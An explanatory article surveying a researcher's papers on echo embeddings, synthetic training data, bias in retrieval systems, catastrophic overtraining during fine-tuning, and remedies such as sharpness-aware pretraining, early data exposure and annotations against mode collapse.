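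The solution is to give the model an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence", followed by the sentence twice, and average only over the second copy. By the time the model reaches the second "She", it has already read the whole sentence. Springer and colleagues call the results echo embeddings. They tested them on sentences that began identically but ended differently. Ordinary embeddings can't tell the identical openings apart, but echo embeddings computed from the openings alone were usually closer between a sentence and its paraphrase than between that sentence and one with a different meaning.

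They then used MTEB, a benchmark of 56 English datasets for search, classification and other tasks. The scores without fine-tuning come from a subset of these datasets, so they can't be compared with the fine-tuned scores.

| Model | Ordinary embeddings | Echo embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no fine-tuning | 45.88 | 55.07 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 44.65 | 50.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, no fine-tuning | 45.15 | 55.60 |
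| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned for embeddings | 63.98 | 64.68 |

The gains without fine-tuning are large but not uniform. LLaMA-2-7B's retrieval score fell from 18.63 to 16.12, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across every type of task. An earlier method, which asks the model to summarize the text in one word and uses the numbers at the last token, did almost as well with Mistral-7B, scoring 54.96. Springer and colleagues found that this method depends more on the exact wording of the prompt.

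The gain after fine-tuning is much smaller and harder to explain, because the fine-tuned versions in the table use only the last token, which can draw on the whole text even without repetition. Springer and colleagues suggested that the last token may still be affected by poor representations of the earlier ones, or that ordinary embeddings may be a worse starting point for fine-tuning, but they tested neither idea. Letting the model read in both directions before fine-tuning it gave 64.23, slightly below the score with repetition.

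The main drawback of echo embeddings is that reading the text twice doubles the computation. *Causal2Vec* (2025) presents itself as an alternative that needs less computation, adding a special token to carry context instead of a second copy of the text. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) also notes the extra computation but still uses echo embeddings as a standard method for comparison.

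### Synthetic data and biased retrieval

In 2025, Springer led *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders*, with Vaibhav Adlakha, Siva Reddy, Raghunathan and Marius Mosbach. Many leading embedding models had been trained on unpublished text written by other language models, so the team recreated and released such a dataset. Adding it to the training data raised one Mistral model's average score on the MTEB benchmark from 65.4 to 66.9. To see where the gains came from, they then trained models on all 16 combinations of four types of synthetic data. Scores on most individual tasks did not improve significantly, and some fell. For example, training on pairs of short queries and long documents raised reranking scores by 0.27 points but lowered sentence similarity scores by 1.34. Data from a stronger language model might give different results.

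Taeyoun Kim led the other paper, on systems that retrieve a document and pass it to a language model to help it answer. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested these systems with questions that have both male and female correct answers, such as the name of a famous athlete. It scored bias from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women), and found that the bias of the whole system rises linearly with that of the embedding model. Llama 405B scored −0.57 alone and −0.64 with an ordinary embedding model. To give balanced results, Llama needed an embedding model with a bias of about 0.32 toward women, which Kim and colleagues could produce by fine-tuning a model with only 109 million parameters. The method worked less well for political bias, because the language models were less sensitive to the retrieved documents. The embedding bias needed to balance a system also varies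 between language models, so developers would have to test each system to find it.

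## Why can longer pretraining make a language model harder to fine-tune, and what remedies has he tested?

Springer's best-known paper describes a case where a better pretrained model does not stay better after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. He wrote it with Raghunathan, Sachin Goyal, Xiang Yue and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, Kaiyue Wen of Stanford, Tanishq Kumar of Harvard and Sadhika Malladi of Princeton. They released it in March 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

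The question matters because developers now pretrain small models for a very long time. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Training for this long is expensive but produces a capable model that is cheap to run.

### The result on OLMo-1B

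Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Its developers had released checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in pretraining. The team fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each.

More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. It also scored up to 3% worse than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

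The effect varied with the task. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its score on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining. But it also lost more of its text abilities, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the loss outweighed the gain from the extra pretraining.

They did not see the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which they tested with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The paper leaves open why, but larger models may just need more data before the decline begins. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for OLMo-1B but only about 430 for the larger model.

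### Why the damage grows

Springer and his co-authors called the decline "catastrophic overtraining" and explained it by two trends. As pretraining continues, the base model improves more and more slowly. It also becomes more fragile, so a change of the same size to its weights does more damage. They called this progressive sensitivity. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model starts to get worse once the damage grows faster than the base model improves.

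These invented numbers show how that can happen (lower loss is better):

| Pretraining tokens | Loss of base model | Damage from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 trillion | 2.80 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 3 trillion | 2.70 | 0.25 | 2.95 |

The third trillion tokens improve the base model by 0.10 but add 0.15 to the damage.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints can't establish this explanation on their own. They come from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had both more training data and a lower learning rate. The team therefore pretrained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

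They first added random noise to the weights of these models and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The increase in perplexity from a given amount of noise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. As pretraining went on, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose, as in the invented table, and with more noise it started rising earlier.

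Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further, so it did more damage and the decline began earlier.

In practice, developers choose the learning rate to suit the new task. A lower one protects old abilities but may leave the model worse at the new task. The outcome therefore depends on how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer:

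- If it stays the same, both the new task and the old abilities eventually suffer.
- If it falls slowly, the new task may keep improving while the old abilities suffer.
- If it falls quickly, both can keep improving.

The team then chose the best learning rate for each of its 30-million-parameter models on six fine-tuning datasets. Perplexity on web text still eventually got worse on four of the datasets, and performance on the new task got worse on two. Choosing the learning rate well therefore prevents only some of the decline.

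### What the theory assumes

The paper also analyzes a much simpler system, a two-layer network $W_1W_2$ with no activation function that learns to reproduce a fixed $d \times d$ matrix. The matrix is a sum of independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ (its singular values). Starting from small weights, the network learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first.

Suppose someone adds random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight after pretraining. Learning the $n$th pattern before the noise arrives changes the final loss by about

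$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$ removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but the noise then disrupts what was learned, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 1, for example, learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker patterns, so eventually each new one raises the loss.

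The analysis assumes that the fine-tuning task has the same patterns as pretraining, but with different strengths. If the network hasn't learned a pattern by the end of pretraining, fine-tuning leaves it at zero. Otherwise, fine-tuning moves the pattern to its new strength, which adds about $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the pretraining loss. Whenever the new strength is more than twice the old one, this increase is larger than the $(\sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ reduction in loss from learning the pattern.

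Springer and his co-authors proved that overtraining is inevitable in this model if the weaker patterns are strong enough in the new task and nothing restrains fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the decline but makes the network learn the new task less well. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible in a simple system, but not whether real fine-tuning tasks differ from pretraining in this way.

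They became more cautious about how general the effect is. In an abstract for a workshop talk, they called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal." In the ICML abstract, they dropped that phrase and wrote that extended pretraining "can" make models harder to fine-tune. In the main text of the ICML version, they still conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal, but this is a weaker claim than universal catastrophic overtraining, because a model can become more fragile without getting worse after fine-tuning if the base model improves fast enough.

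### Later tests and a rival explanation

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines how much small disturbances during fine-tuning change the final model. Longer pretraining made OLMo less stable in this sense when it was fine-tuned on math problems, and an older kind of language model showed a similar result. These results partly support progressive sensitivity, but stability is a different measure from benchmark performance.

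Springer's finding that longer pretraining can make models harder to fine-tune is compatible with earlier research that seems to point the other way. Gadre and colleagues found that heavily pretrained models keep improving predictably on benchmarks, but *EvoLM* (2025) notes that they mostly looked at models before any post-training. Springer and his co-authors also found that base models keep improving.

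Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) raise a more serious challenge, about the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, they argue that models become fragile because developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. The large steps of a high learning rate tend to push a model out of regions where the loss rises steeply. Smaller steps let it settle in these sharp regions, and fine-tuning then does more damage.

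They also fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each, using a range of learning rates. Among versions with the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. This agrees with the 2025 finding that high learning rates in fine-tuning make overtraining worse.

Their explanation could account for the OLMo-1B result, where the learning rate fell as the data increased. The small models in the 2025 paper are harder to explain this way, because they became more fragile with more data even though they all ended at a learning rate of zero. But longer runs also include more steps at low learning rates, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of low learning rates.

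*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again uses OLMo-1B, this time to compare an abrupt switch from pretraining data to fine-tuning data with a gradual one. The gradual switch reduced the damage from overtraining while the model still learned the new task well. Mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data throughout, a method known as replay, also helped. Springer and his co-authors had previously suggested replay as a possible remedy but had not tested it.

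### Pretraining for lower sharpness

Springer's own work in 2026 has mostly looked for remedies earlier in training. In the study of sharpness-aware pretraining, Ishaan Watts and Catherine Li were equal first authors. Springer, a co-adviser, was fourth of five. They reasoned that if fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

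where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the change. Halving the curvature should therefore halve the forgetting, even if fine-tuning moves the weights just as far.

Watts and colleagues compared two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. AdamW is the standard optimizer, while SAM seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. After a 60-million-parameter AdamW model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning it on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.5. The rise was 0.1 for a SAM model that had learned the code equally well, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It remained when they compared base models with the same pretraining loss, so slower training alone doesn't explain it.

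Two simpler changes to AdamW, raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final period when the rate is lowered, also reduced forgetting. In one comparison using the same amount of data, lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best results after fine-tuning. This supports Rofin and colleagues' view that the learning rate schedule itself matters.

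Because SAM requires extra computation, the team also tried using it only near the end of pretraining. They took an OLMo-2-1B model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with either SAM or the usual method. The SAM version was slightly worse before fine-tuning, averaging 42.9 on benchmarks against 43.2. But it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one set of math problems, 22% less on another, and 35% less after instruction tuning. It also lost 40% less performance when the team compressed its weights to 4 bits each.

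The results for a fourth dataset, about music, are unclear. The paper's results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but its conclusion reports no improvement on this one.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) later studied a related question about Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each update so that weak directions in the gradient count as much as strong ones. Springer was again a co-adviser, so this is not an independent test of his earlier work. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters. With well-chosen settings, Muon consistently reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. After fine-tuning, however, Muon's models were better only when pretrained on relatively little data.

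On one math dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. This is good evidence that choosing an optimizer by pretraining loss can be misleading. The experiment compares two optimizers at each amount of data, so it doesn't test whether more pretraining makes a fine-tuned model worse.

### Showing the model the data earlier

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer teaches a model a skill and a customer then fine-tunes it for something else. Lawrence Feng led the study, and Springer was third of five authors. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one experiment, they then trained the models on text about music and finally on text about chemistry.

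Some models had already seen part of the music text during pretraining. This made almost no difference right after the music training, but after the chemistry training, the models that had seen more of it early had forgotten less about music. A developer who tested the models before releasing them would have missed this benefit.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, so the team ran a second comparison in which every model saw each piece of music text exactly once. Saving all of it for the music stage gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage.

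They explained this with the same kind of linear network as in the 2025 paper. Without early exposure to music, the network never forms patterns specific to it, so it has to learn music by altering patterns that it also uses for other text, and chemistry training then overwrites those patterns. Early exposure gives music its own patterns, which chemistry training doesn't change.

They found similar benefits in models with a billion parameters, and when instruction following was either the first skill or the final task. But they measured loss instead of performance on practical tasks and did not test reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training.

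### Keeping variety after post-training

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more alike. For example, a fine-tuned model asked repeatedly for a story may reuse similar characters and plots. Springer led a study of this problem with nine co-authors, seven of them from Apple.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer well and which subjects to choose. Learning the second is often undesirable because fine-tuning data covers a much narrower range than pretraining data.

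To separate them, they put short tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad," before passages of the pretraining text. During fine-tuning, the model sees tags for each answer but is almost never trained to predict them, so its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When later asked for a story, the model generates tags, then writes a story to match.

They measured variety by having another language model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes, then averaging the entropy of these labels. The average is higher when the stories spread over more possibilities.

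| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The paper bases its claim of six times less diversity collapse on the largest model, which lost 1.68 points of diversity with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.26 with annotations. The same calculation gives about 3.7 times for the smallest model and 2.3 times for the middle one, so six is the best of the three results. With annotations, average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed within about 1.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every model size.

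The main drawback is that developers have to add the tags during pretraining. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model scored just 7.06.

### A geometric measure that doesn't predict performance

If pretraining loss is a poor guide to how a model will fine-tune, a measurement of its weights might do better. Springer was second of four authors on a test of one candidate, led by Atharva Kulkarni of the University of Southern California. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, examined the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. They measured its effective rank:

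$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and if one is much larger than the rest, the result is close to 1.

Earlier researchers had linked a low effective rank to poor performance in small models. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters and found many exceptions. The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did some poor ones. The measure mostly reflected training settings such as batch size (the number of examples per update) and did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning.

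They also reported that their models remained stable "even under extreme over-training", referring to the base model's loss during pretraining. This does not contradict the 2025 paper, which also found that base models keep improving. Its claim is about what happens after someone changes the weights.

Another of Kulkarni and colleagues' results is consistent with the 2025 paper. After compression, their 4-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens did worse than versions trained on less data.

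### Advice to developers

Springer's 2025 paper recommends that developers consider the whole training process when they decide on model size and data. In two other papers he co-wrote, Watts and colleagues recommend choosing learning rates, schedules and optimizers by how well the model performs after post-training, and Feng and colleagues recommend making resistance to forgetting during later fine-tuning a goal from the start, instead of leaving customers to deal with it.

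The 2025 paper found the decline in the one-billion-parameter OLMo model but not in the larger one, and Springer and his co-authors warned that efforts to make models smaller would probably make overtraining worse. VentureBeat's *Researchers warn of catastrophic overtraining in large language models* suggested that businesses would probably get more reliable results by fine-tuning smaller models trained on less data, but the advice about size doesn't follow from the paper.
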